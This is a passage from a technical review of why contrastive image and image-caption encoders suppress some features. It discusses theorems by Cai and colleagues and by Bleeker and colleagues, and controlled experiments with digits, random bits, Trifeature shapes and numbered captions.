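| Shared by both captions, $S$ | $I(x; c_A; c_B)$ | Boats, car |
| Specific to caption A, $C_A$ | $I(x; c_A \mid c_B)$ | The car is red |
| Specific to caption B, $C_B$ | $I(x; c_B \mid c_A)$ | The car is on a street |
| In neither caption, $\neg R$ | $H(x \mid c_A, c_B)$ | Everything else, such as the colour of the boats |

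A representation $z$ of the image is sufficient for caption A if $I(z; c_A) = I(x; c_A)$, meaning that it keeps all the information the image contains about that caption. It is minimally sufficient if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the image. The minimally sufficient representation for caption A keeps the boats, the car and the colour red, but drops the street and everything neither caption mentions. The one for caption B keeps the street and drops the red. Bleeker and colleagues call a representation task-optimal if it is sufficient for both captions, so that it contains $S$, $C_A$ and $C_B$.

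Bleeker and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that contrastive training produces minimally sufficient representations and never task-optimal ones. However, the proof assumes minimal sufficiency. They acknowledge that the loss has no explicit term for compressing the image, and cite earlier evidence that features get suppressed anyway. The proof's main inequality also compares information about both captions with information about only one, so it would hold even for a task-optimal representation.

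A further problem is that the proof considers one caption at a time. During training, the image encoder has no access to the caption, and both captions appear once in every pass through the data. An encoder that drops "red" will sometimes fail on caption A, and one that drops the street will sometimes fail on caption B. The loss therefore rewards keeping both details if there is room for them. The argument for dropping information is much stronger for $\neg R$, which helps with neither caption. (The paper's experiments, which add matching digits to images and captions, concern competition between features that both contain.)

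### Omitted and altered variables

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, prove that the encoder drops uncaptioned information, but for a different loss. In their model, a vector $s$ of semantic variables, such as shape, size and colour, generates both the image and its text:

$$x = g_x(s, m_x), \qquad t = g_t(\tilde{s}_{\theta}, m_t).$$

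Here $m_x$ covers variation that only the image has, such as camera noise, and $m_t$ covers variation that only the text has, such as writing style. Both generating functions are smooth and invertible, so the image contains complete information about $s$. The text may differ from the image in two ways:

- *Selection bias* leaves some semantic variables out of the text. Only a fixed subset $I_\theta$ gets in.
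- *Perturbation bias* replaces the values of some variables in the text with random ones, at least some of the time. These variables form a subset $I_\rho$ of $I_\theta$.

The caption for a photograph of a large black cat might describe a red cat if selection leaves out size and perturbation affects colour. Shape is then the only variable that always reaches the text intact. The $n$ retained variables, $s_{\text{ret}}$, are those in $I_\theta$ but not in $I_\rho$. The semantic variables may depend on one another in any way.

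The theorem uses a surrogate for the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x) - f_t(t)\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(f_x(x)) + H(f_t(t))\right].$$

The first term brings matching embeddings together, like alignment in Wang and Isola's analysis. The entropies play the part of uniformity and are highest when the embeddings spread evenly over the available space, which here is an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length one. Theorem 4.1 states that at every global minimum there is a smooth function $h$ such that, with probability one,

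$$f_x(x) = f_t(t) = h(s_{\text{ret}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \det J_h(s_{\text{ret}}) \neq 0,$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of $h$'s partial derivatives. Both embeddings depend on the retained variables and on nothing else. The condition on the determinant means that $h$ can be inverted in a small region around almost any value of $s_{\text{ret}}$, so small changes in the retained variables always show up in the embedding.

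The proof starts by showing that the loss can't be negative, because no distribution on this cube has entropy above zero. The loss is exactly zero for an encoder pair that extracts the retained variables and rescales them to fill the cube evenly. So at any minimum, matching embeddings are identical and fill the cube evenly.

If only the size of the cat changes, the caption and its embedding stay the same. The image embedding has to equal the caption's, so it can't depend on size. For colour, the same photograph may come with the word "black" or the word "red", and both captions must have the same embedding as the photograph. The text embedding therefore can't depend on the colour word, so the image embedding can't depend on colour either. Finally, an encoder must use all $n$ variables to fill $n$ dimensions evenly with them.

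### How far the theorem reaches

In the earlier construction, the image encoder stored size in a dimension that the text embeddings didn't use, so matching embeddings would never coincide. This mismatch raises the surrogate loss, but CLIP's loss may allow it because CLIP can compensate by adjusting its temperature. Cai and colleagues note that the surrogate and the contrastive loss need not have the same minima, even with infinitely large batches.

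The surrogate also treats errors unusually strictly, counting a variable as perturbed if its value in the text has any positive probability of being wrong. If colour words were wrong in just 1% of captions, the embedding would omit colour completely. Ordinary contrastive training gives the model no reason to discard colour completely in this case. With ten equally common colours and errors spread evenly over the other nine, the colour word still carries about 97% of the information that an always-correct one would.

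The result depends just as much on embedding width. With fewer dimensions than retained variables, an encoder can fill the cube while leaving some of those variables out, much as a single rich factor was enough in Robinson and colleagues' construction. With more dimensions, the surrogate loss is infinite unless the embedding also encodes something else, because $n$ variables cannot fill more than $n$ dimensions. The theorem therefore assumes that the designer has matched the width to the number of retained variables, which nobody can count for web captions. It also assumes that the variables are continuous, which excludes a choice among ten colour words.

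Even for retained variables, recovery is only local. Small changes in a variable change the embedding, but distant values can share the same one. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) concluded that contrastive training can recover the factors two modalities share as a block, meaning that the embedding may mix them with each other but not with anything else. An earlier version of Cai and colleagues' paper also claimed global recovery. The latest revision replaces this with the local claim and gives a counterexample to the global one. Two retained variables, $u_1$ and $u_2$, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the encoder wraps $u_2$ around a circle twice before mapping the result back to a square. Every small change in the variables still changes the embedding, and the embeddings fill the square evenly, so the loss is zero. But $u_2 = 0.2$ and $u_2 = 0.7$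 give the same embedding whenever $u_1$ is the same, so no probe could tell them apart, even though every caption contains the exact value of $u_2$.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it describes what training would approach as the dataset grows. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't change which variables the optimal encoder represents, but mentioning size in the captions would. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend considering what captions cover as well as how many there are.

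### Omitted variables that a probe can still predict

Under the theorem, an omitted variable has no direct effect on the embedding. It may still be predictable from the embedding if it correlates with a retained variable, as Cai and colleagues note in Remark 4.1. For example, if size and colour are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, a probe can predict 36% of the variance in size from an embedding that contains only colour. Changing an object's size without changing its colour would not change that embedding.

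Cai and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten Gaussian semantic variables, five image-specific variables and five text-specific variables. Random invertible networks turned these into "images" and "texts". They trained two seven-layer encoders with a contrastive loss rather than the surrogate, for 100,000 steps in batches of 6,144, and set the embedding width to the number of retained variables. A small nonlinear probe then predicted each variable from the embeddings. They report $R^2$, the share of variance that the probe predicts, averaged over three runs.

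When the ten variables were independent, $R^2$ was close to 1 for retained variables and close to 0 for omitted ones. When they were correlated, the probe could partly predict some omitted variables. Two further tests, one with a mismatched width and one with both biases, show how large this effect can be. The ranges below cover linear and nonlinear probes on both encoders.

| Setting | Relation between variables | $R^2$, retained | $R^2$, omitted or perturbed |
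|---|---|---|---|
| 3 retained, 7 omitted, width 5 | Independent | 0.96–1.00 | 0.00–0.04 |
| 3 retained, 7 omitted, width 5 | Correlated | 0.98–1.00 | 0.09–0.43 |
| 6 retained, 2 perturbed, 2 omitted | Independent | 0.95–0.99 | 0.00–0.01 |
| 6 retained, 2 perturbed, 2 omitted | Correlated | 0.97–0.99 | 0.53–0.68 |

In the first row, ordinary contrastive training left the omitted variables out of the embedding, at least when they were independent. This held even at width 5, where the surrogate would force in two extra variables' worth of information. The evidence on perturbation is narrower. The simulation altered each perturbed variable in 75% of texts, using noise whose variance averaged ten times the variable's own in the independent case, so it doesn't test whether rare or small errors would have the same effect. Cai and colleagues found similar patterns on two image datasets with generated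 captions.

### Concepts that captions name some of the time

Selection bias omits a variable from every caption or from none. Real captions mention most concepts occasionally, and Cai and colleagues leave omission that varies randomly from caption to caption to future work.

The example with two sizes suggests how partial omission affects the incentive to represent size. Let $q$ be the caption presence of size, the probability that a caption names it. When the model has to choose an image for a caption that names size, representing size lowers the loss by 0.26 nats, as it did in image-only training. For any other caption it makes no difference, so the average reduction is $0.26q$. At a caption presence of 1% that is only 0.0026 nats, but it is still positive, so an encoder with enough width would have to represent size to reach the minimum. When width or training time is short, however,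 training can easily leave size out in favor of features that lower the loss more.

In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) find a similar difference between rare and absent captions for text embeddings. They hold the image embeddings fixed and calculate the best text embedding for each concept in a hierarchy such as animal, dog and labrador. Each image has one caption, which can be any concept on its branch. Under a simplified, linear contrastive loss, the text embedding for "dog" depends on the average of the images with that caption.

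Suppose dog images lose this caption at random, with the same probability for every breed. The mix of breeds among the $m$ images that keep it will differ slightly from the original mix, but the resulting error averages zero. Its expected size is at most $R/\sqrt{m}$, where $R$ is the distance from the typical dog embedding to that of the least typical breed. With 10,000 captions left, this is at most 1% of $R$, however many captions were lost. If people are more likely to write "dog" for some breeds than for others, the error may not average zero.

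Concepts without any captions all receive the same text embedding. Swapping the text embeddings of two such concepts leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss has only one minimum, so the two embeddings must be equal there. Nguyen and colleagues also prove this for InfoNCE with a penalty on large text embeddings. The image embeddings are fixed in this analysis, so they may still separate the uncaptioned concepts, but the model couldn't find those concepts from a text query.

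### When omission might help

Leaving a variable out of captions can help if its distribution changes after training. Under Cai and colleagues' Corollary 4.2, the optimal encoder depends only on the stable variables when the omitted and perturbed variables are exactly those whose distribution shifts between training and use. A designer could, for instance, remove mentions of image style from captions so that the encoder treats photographs and drawings alike.

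In the simulation, they trained a classifier on the embeddings to predict a label computed from the first five variables. They then distorted variables nine and ten and tested the classifier without retraining it. Suitable omissions or perturbations improved its accuracy on the shifted data. This is a favourable case, because the label was not computed from the shifted variables and they knew in advance which variables would shift. On the original data, regression tasks generally benefited from retaining more variables.

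Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, reach a less favourable view of omission. They analyse linear encoders with a linear contrastive loss and show that the similarity between an image with features $\mu'$ and a text with features $\mu''$ is approximately

$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\mu'_i\,\mu''_j,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between feature $i$ in training images and feature $j$ in their captions. Consequently, an image feature that captions never mention still affects the similarity if it correlates with one that they do mention. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, grass raises an image's similarity to "cow" even if no caption contains the word "grass".

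To put numbers on their cow example, suppose the animal is a cow or a camel, with grass behind 95% of the cows and sand behind 95% of the camels. The animal's visual feature averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of 1 because individuals look different. The background feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The formula then gives the following results for captions that only name the animal and for captions that also describe its appearance.

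| Captions | Weight on the animal | Weight on the background | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 97% | 54% |
| Name and appearance | 2.0 | 0.9 | 93% | 71% |

The background has the same weight in both cases, although neither set of captions mentions it. Captions that describe the animal double the weight on the animal, which makes the classifier more accurate when a cow is on sand. This agrees with the paper's general conclusion that rich captions improve robustness and captions consisting only of class labels do not.

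The two theories therefore predict different results when only an uncaptioned background changes. In Cai and colleagues' model, the image embedding stays the same, because a sufficiently flexible encoder can identify the animal perfectly from the image, and using the background would only worsen the alignment. In the linear model, the embedding shifts, because the loss gives weight to anything that correlates with the caption. A real network that detects grass more easily than cows may well behave more like the linear model. If so, deleting "grass" from the captions would not stop it from using grass as a shortcut.

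## Experiments with images built from competing features

To test whether one feature keeps another out of an embedding, an experimenter has to change the first and leave the second alone. This is close to impossible with web photographs, because nobody can list all their features, so researchers assemble their own images. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020, revised 2021), Chen and colleagues built three such datasets. Their experiments, mostly with SimCLR, showed that feature suppression is an effect researchers can increase or decrease at will.

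### Digits as competitors

The first dataset combines photographs from ImageNet with handwritten digits from MNIST. Each photograph gets one digit image, copied to nine fixed positions before augmentation so that the digit generally appears in both views. The experimenters control how many different digit images they use. When they use only a few, many photographs share each digit image, so it does little to identify the matching view, but when they use thousands, the digit image alone almost identifies the photograph.

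As the number of different digits grew, a linear probe on SimCLR's features recognised digits better and ImageNet objects much worse. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A supervised network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet labels classified the objects about equally well however many digits there were, so the digits were not hiding the objects. The fall in object accuracy is better evidence of competition than the rise in digit accuracy, because the rise could partly be due to more varied training digits.

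Each image in the second dataset contains two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear probe classified the fixed-size digit.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Supervised | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
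| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 70 pixels | 19.8% | 74.5% | 99.1% | 16.9% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, most of the drop in accuracy on the small digit happens as the larger digit grows from 50 to 60 pixels. Beyond that, the probe identifies the small digit barely better than it does from an untrained network. It identifies the larger digit with about 99% accuracy at every size. The small digit stays the same size throughout, and the supervised results show that it remains legible. Chen and colleagues also ran the probe on images with a single digit, where no larger digit could interfere, and found that the network had failed to learn small digits during training.

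Several objects in an image do not by themselves cause suppression. In a related experiment with digits all 28 pixels wide, SimCLR's probe accuracy was 98.9% with either one or eight digits on the canvas and 96.4% with sixteen. The same filters can probably recognize every digit of a given size, so a model that learns to recognize one can recognize the others too. Filters for digits 80 pixels wide are less useful for digits 20 pixels wide.

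### Random bits and batch size

In the third and most artificial dataset, Chen and colleagues added channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, and filled them with a random binary number unrelated to the image's content. Every pixel in an image carries the same number, and the augmentations don't change it, so it is identical in the two views.

Adding just a few bits sharply lowered probe accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced accuracy to the level expected of a network that ignores the picture. The information added is even less than the nominal bit count, because the random draws sometimes repeat.

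The earlier calculation with colours and shapes explains why so few bits can suppress the picture's features so strongly. With $k$ random bits there are $2^k$ equally likely codes, so a negative shares the positive's code with probability $2^{-k}$. An encoder that represents only the bits again has a loss of $\mathbb{E}[\log(1+B)]$, where $B$ is the number of negatives that share the positive's code. Also encoding the picture could reduce the loss by at most this amount.

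| Random bits | Average number of 1,024 negatives with the same code | Loss that encoding the picture could still remove | Negatives needed for one shared code on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.48 nats | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 nats | 1,024 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 nats | 32,768 |
| 30 | 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 nats | 1.07 billion |

Each added bit halves the number of negatives that share the code, so the batch has to double to keep the same incentive. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by training networks on images of random bits, with only the part of the loss that spreads embeddings out. That part of the loss levelled off after a few bits, and they estimated that 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images, larger than most datasets.

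This explanation is incomplete. In the calculation, encoding the picture still lowers the loss by 0.57 nats when there are ten added bits, yet the measured accuracy started falling after only a few. The encoders therefore did not achieve the full reduction available, whether because of limited width, the actual temperature or the course of training. A shortage of negatives also cannot explain the suppression seen in preliminary tests of BYOL, a related method that uses no negatives. Several other changes, including different contrastive losses and a stored queue of past embeddings as extra negatives, did not prevent suppression either. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy when there were no added bits.

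A variational autoencoder of the same size was much less affected in the MNIST version of this test. The autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. Its loss penalises errors in every channel, so reproducing the random bits perfectly doesn't reduce the penalty for errors in the digit's pixels. The two features may still compete for space in the vector, but encoding one doesn't make the other useless for lowering the loss, as it can in contrastive matching.

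*Zero-Flow Encoders*, a more recent paper, proposes a loss meant to give an encoder a similar incentive without making it reconstruct pixels. The loss requires the embedding to retain everything in the input that helps predict a second view, so keeping only a watermark would not be enough if the two views also share an object. The paper reports that encoders trained this way avoid the shortcut problem.

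### Coloured shapes with controlled correlations

Experiments with random bits show that suppression can be total, but random bits don't resemble anything in a photograph. Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset uses more natural competing features. Each image shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. Each of the 1,000 combinations has 100 versions, with the shape in a random position and the shape and texture at random angles, for a total of 100,000 images. *SynCo* (2026) still uses the dataset, training on pairs of images and reserving 200 of the 1,000 combinations for testing.

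Hermann and Lampinen used supervised training to teach AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, to name one factor, such as shape. They varied how closely a second factor, such as colour, was tied to the first. At a level of 0.1 the two factors are independent, at 0.5 half of all triangles are red, for example, and at 1.0 every triangle is red. They then trained probes on images in which the factors were uncorrelated, so a probe could not guess the shape from the colour.

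| Relation between the two factors | Result for the second factor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | Generally harder to read than from an untrained network, by about the same amount at every level |
| 0.9 | Slightly easier to read than from an untrained network |
| 1.0 (either factor gives the answer) | One factor is much easier to read than the other: colour beats shape, and shape beats texture |

At 1.0, where both factors predicted the label perfectly, the losing factor was sometimes harder to read from the network after training than before. For example, when colour and shape were interchangeable, training AlexNet made shape less readable from two of its upper layers. The order of preference matched how easily each factor could be read from an untrained network, so probing a network before training may predict, with little compute, which of two interchangeable factors it will favour.

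The levels in this table do not carry over directly to contrastive training. In the first two rows, the first factor completely determines the label, so the second adds no information at any level of correlation, and the flat suppression is not very surprising. In contrastive training, the second factor helps identify the match unless the first factor perfectly predicts the second, and in the earlier calculation the second factor's value fell steadily as the correlation rose. A contrastive version of this experiment might therefore show a gradual decline.

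Hermann and Lampinen also tested what happens when the easier feature is less reliable. They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs containing two features that predicted the label. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one depended on whether two particular inputs differed. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the networks relied more on the easy one. When the easy feature was more predictive, even nonlinear probes trained on extra data could not recover the hard one well. The experiment used only 256 training examples, which may exaggerate the preference for easy features, but it shows that a network can rely more on the less reliable feature.

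### Temperature and hard negatives

Robinson and colleagues used Trifeature to train contrastive encoders with SimCLR at various temperatures. They also trained encoders with hard negative sampling, which picks negatives more often the closer they are to the item being matched. They left out the usual colour distortions, which would have removed colour as a competing feature.

Encoders trained with high temperatures and easy negatives represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Low temperatures and hard negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. A second dataset, STL-digits, gave the same kind of trade-off. Its images are photographs of ten kinds of object, overlaid with nine copies of a handwritten digit. Harder negatives or lower temperatures made the objects easier to read from the embedding and the digits harder. At the easiest settings, a probe recognised the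 objects less accurately than it had before the encoder was trained.

The weights the loss gives to negatives explain the direction of this effect. An encoder that relies on colour might give ten same-colour negatives a similarity of 0.9 and 90 others a similarity of 0.2. The same-colour negatives then receive 31% of the total weight at a temperature of 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.07. At the lower temperature, almost all the training signal comes from comparisons in which colour is useless, which is close to the situation in Robinson and colleagues' second proposition.

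This experiment produced the 33 Trifeature encoders mentioned earlier, among which those with lower loss encoded shape and texture less well. Among seven encoders trained on STL-digits, lower loss similarly went with better encoding of digits and worse encoding of objects. But Robinson and colleagues evaluated every encoder's loss at a temperature of 0.5, regardless of its training temperature. This gives encoders trained at 0.5 an advantage, and high temperatures also favour colour and digits. The correlations may therefore largely reflect the trade-off between features as temperature changes.

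The loss of accuracy on the easy feature at lower temperatures also varies between experiments. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures, and a probe identified colour perfectly at all three. Shape accuracy was 66% at a temperature of 0.1, 81% at 0.25 and 44% at 0.5, so the lowest temperature wasn't the best for shape. In the experiment with two digits, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 doubled accuracy on the small digit when the other was 80 pixels wide, and reduced accuracy on the large digit by only about one point. Temperature affects which features an encoder represents, but the sharp trade-off that Robinson and colleagues observed seems to depend on the details of training.

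### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted a method that would improve some features without sacrificing others. They proposed implicit feature modification, which makes each comparison harder by altering the embeddings instead of the images. It computes the highest loss an adversary could cause by moving the embeddings of the positive and the negatives, each by at most $\varepsilon$.

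The answer has a simple formula. Let $v$ be the embedding of the item being matched. The loss depends on the positive's embedding $v^+$ only through the similarity $s^+ = v^\top v^+$, and on each negative's embedding $v_i^-$ only through $s_i = v^\top v_i^-$. Since $v$ has length one, a move of length $\varepsilon$ can change either similarity by at most $\varepsilon$. Subtracting $\varepsilon v$ from the positive lowers $s^+$ by exactly that amount, and adding $\varepsilon v$ to a negative raises $s_i$ by the same amount. The loss always rises when $s^+$ falls or $s_i$ rises, so these moves are the worst possible ones, and the computer doesn't have to search for them. Substituting them into InfoNCE gives

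$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^m e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}} = \log\left(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau}\right).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, and the extra computation is negligible.

Robinson and colleagues interpret the change as removing whichever features the encoder currently uses, so that it also has to learn others. To illustrate this, they modified the embedding of a car photograph and looked up the nearest real image. After a small modification, the nearest image was a different car with a similar pose and colour. After a large one, it was another type of vehicle in a different pose and colour.

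In the right-hand form of the equation, the factor $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ has the same effect as listing every negative that many times, which suggests a more modest interpretation. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each negative counts about 1.5 times at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55 times at 0.05. The loss therefore levels off later, which should leave more incentive to learn further features. But unlike lowering the temperature, the method does not change the negatives' relative weights. It also adds no new negatives, so if an easy feature already separates the positive from everything in the batch, that feature is still useful in every comparison.

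The method raised probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture on Trifeature at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly, without harming digit recognition. The gains on ordinary image collections were also small. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of past embeddings as negatives. For the runs with modification, it shows the best result across the values of $\varepsilon$ that Robinson and colleagues tried.

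| Dataset | MoCo-v2 | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (100 ImageNet categories) | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| STL-10 | 92.4% | 92.9% |

The largest improvement was on chest scans of 9,180 people in a study of chronic lung disease. A linear model explained 0.615 of the variance in one measure of lung function, up from 0.566. Changes in several other outcomes were within the margin of error. These gains are useful in practice, but they don't show that the method reduced suppression. Nobody knows which features the original encoders had suppressed in these images, and harder training comparisons could improve results for other reasons.

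### Learning missed features in stages

Zhang and colleagues take a more direct approach called multistage contrastive learning. They first train an ordinary contrastive encoder and cluster its embeddings. If the encoder relies on colour, the clusters will mostly group images by colour. They then train a second encoder, drawing each item's negatives only from that item's cluster. Colour no longer distinguishes the item from its negatives, so the second encoder has to use other features. Later stages repeat the process with negatives that share the item's cluster from every earlier stage. The final embedding concatenates the outputs of all the encoders, which preserves what the first one learned.

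In terms of the random-bit calculation, this method supplies negatives that share codes, which a random batch lacks. It also avoids the trade-off between features, because no single encoder has to represent them all.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with implicit feature modification and with feature dropout, which alters the input images to disrupt the features in use. One of their datasets, CIFAR-MNIST, adds a random handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 image as a fourth channel. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and selected images so that hair colour, gender and smiling were independent. The table shows linear-probe accuracy.

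| Method | Shape (Trifeature) | Colour (Trifeature) | CIFAR-10 category (CIFAR-MNIST) | Digit (CIFAR-MNIST) | Smiling (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81% | 100% | 29% | 98% | 75% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 100% | 11% | 99% | 70% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 78% | 78% | 86% | 89% |
| Multistage | 100% | 100% | 87% | 99% | 79% |

Implicit feature modification recovered shape almost completely, which supports Robinson and colleagues' result on Trifeature. But on CIFAR-MNIST the encoder still captured almost nothing about the CIFAR-10 image, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. This may be because the details of a handwritten digit are enough to identify the match in nearly every batch, and they would still be enough if the same negatives were given more weight. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

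The multistage method did much better on CIFAR-MNIST, but the comparison favours it because it uses three encoders, while SimCLR and implicit feature modification use one. Each encoder was trained for 200 passes through the data. A fairer baseline would join three ordinary SimCLR encoders that differ only in their random starting weights. An experiment with two clusters per stage partly answers this concern. Each encoder up to stage 4 mostly suppressed the CIFAR-10 images, and then stage 5 abruptly switched from digits to images. By then the method had divided the data into as many as 32 groups. Several extra encoders therefore made little difference until the negatives became similar enough.

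SimCLR is also an unusually weak baseline here. In a separate comparison, an ordinary MoCo-v2 encoder reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 categories and 85% on Trifeature shapes, compared with 10% and 44% for SimCLR. But Chen and colleagues had found that a queue of past embeddings did not prevent suppression by random bits. Changing the training method can therefore remove most of the suppression caused by one competing feature without preventing suppression by another.

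Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning the last six blocks of its image encoder on about 12 million image-caption pairs. They tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP embeds close together despite clear visual differences, such as a rabbit facing left and one facing right. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% overall and from 40% to 80% on questions about colour and appearance, but fell from 26.7% to 6.7% on those about orientation and direction. Each category seems to contain only 15 items, so these category changes are uncertain. The comparison also lacks a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same pairs with ordinary negatives, which would separate the effect of the method from that of further training.

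Wu and colleagues propose a newer alternative that changes the loss. It treats each image as its own class and maximises the variation between images relative to the variation between two views of the same image, summed over the directions of the embedding. They tested it on data with 18 coordinates, of which two separated the classes and 16 contained noise. They made the two views with small random perturbations, so the noise coordinates stayed nearly constant within a pair and a model could use them to identify the pair, much like random bits. In a single run with two classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 58.0% accuracy on SimCLR's embeddings and 85.3% on theirs.

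Wu and colleagues' medical test is less informative. After pretraining on images of white blood cells and fine-tuning on a small set of patients, the model with the new loss correctly classified 18 of 24 new leukaemia patients, compared with 16 for SimCLR. They cite implicit feature modification as an earlier remedy but did not compare against it.

### Planted competitors and real photographs

These experiments can establish cause because the experimenter controls the competing feature. If a probe can no longer identify one digit after the other is enlarged, or an embedding no longer encodes a photograph after a few bits are added, there is little doubt that the change caused the loss. The definitions of suppression don't include this test of cause. Observational studies of released models can't provide it, since a feature missing from an embedding may simply have been rare in the training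 data.

The weakness is that the designer also decides how easy each feature is. NeurIPS reviewers of Hermann and Lampinen's paper raised this point and asked whether the results would transfer to ImageNet. Even the order in which networks favor the Trifeature factors is not fixed. Hermann and Lampinen's supervised networks favored shape over texture, while Robinson and colleagues' contrastive encoders always favored texture. Cropping is a likely reason, since Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their images. A texture can be identified from a patch of at most 10 by 10 pixels, so it survives a crop that cuts a shape in half. When Lampinen and colleagues later made a similar dataset, they drew simpler shapes and textures and did not rotate them, which they expected to make the task slightly easier.

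Real photographs rarely contain a feature that, like a random number, is identical in both views and unrelated to the rest of the image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic, and that controlled experiments on large collections of natural images are very hard. Their clearest natural example of a competing feature is colour distribution. Distorting the colours can counter it, but this kind of remedy requires researchers to already know which feature is competing.

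The CelebA results are closer to what happens with ordinary photographs, because the faces have no added features. A probe on SimCLR's embeddings detected smiling 75% of the time, and feature dropout raised this to 89%, so the original encoder had missed or only weakly encoded something that the same kind of network could learn. The gap is much smaller than on CIFAR-MNIST, and it doesn't show which feature, if any, was competing with the smile.

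*CytoNet* (2025) describes a possible case of feature suppression in microscope images of human brain tissue. For four randomly chosen patches, the closest matches in SimCLR's embedding space had similar tissue structure and blood vessels but often came from different brain areas. The paper interprets this as shortcut learning. However, brain area could be weakly encoded and hardly affect the closest matches, so only a probe for brain area could show whether the information was missing. Showing that blood vessels had displaced it would also require disrupting the vessel patterns during training and checking whether brain area became easier to predict from the embeddings.

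*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, notes that earlier studies either alter the inputs or treat suppression as a fault in the loss or the choice of negatives that can be repaired without changing the dataset. These studies don't show how much the choice of training pairs matters for natural images or sounds.

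## Experiments with toy image-caption models

In image-caption training, an experimenter can change the captions without changing the images. If the image encoder then starts to represent something different, the captions must be the reason. Researchers have changed how often captions mention a factor, or removed it from the captions altogether. They have also added a shortcut to both the image and its caption, much as earlier experimenters added digits and random bits to pairs of images.

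### Matching numbers on images and captions

Bleeker and colleagues used Flickr30k and MS-COCO, which contain 31,000 and about 123,000 everyday photographs, each with five captions. They assigned each image a unique six-digit number, drew it across the top in handwritten MNIST digits, and added it to the end of all five captions. A caption about a baseball player at bat, for instance, ends in "1 0 1 9 9 2". They added the numbers after augmentation so that cropping couldn't cut them off, and kept changing the handwriting so that a model couldn't match pairs by memorising pen strokes. A model that can read the numbers can match every pair, even though they are unrelated to what the photographs show.

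They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on these pairs for five passes through the data. They also trained VSE++, an older image-caption model, from scratch on the same pairs for 30 passes, using InfoNCE instead of its usual loss. To test each model, they ranked all captions for each image and all images for each caption, and measured how often a correct match appeared in the top one, five and ten results. The score is the sum of these six percentages, with a maximum of 600.

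| Model and dataset | Trained and tested without numbers | Trained and tested with numbers | Trained with numbers, tested without | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 600 | 436.2 | 3.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 600 | 149.4 | 0.6 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 600 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 600 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Without the numbers, VSE++ does no better than random ranking. CLIP keeps some of its ability but scores lower than before fine-tuning, so a few passes through numbered data damaged features it already had.

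The damage from the added numbers depends on their being useful for matching images to captions. To test whether the digits were simply covering up or distracting from the rest of the image, Bleeker and colleagues put numbers on only the images or only the captions, where they cannot help with matching. CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++'s dropped slightly only when the numbers were in the captions, mainly on MS-COCO.

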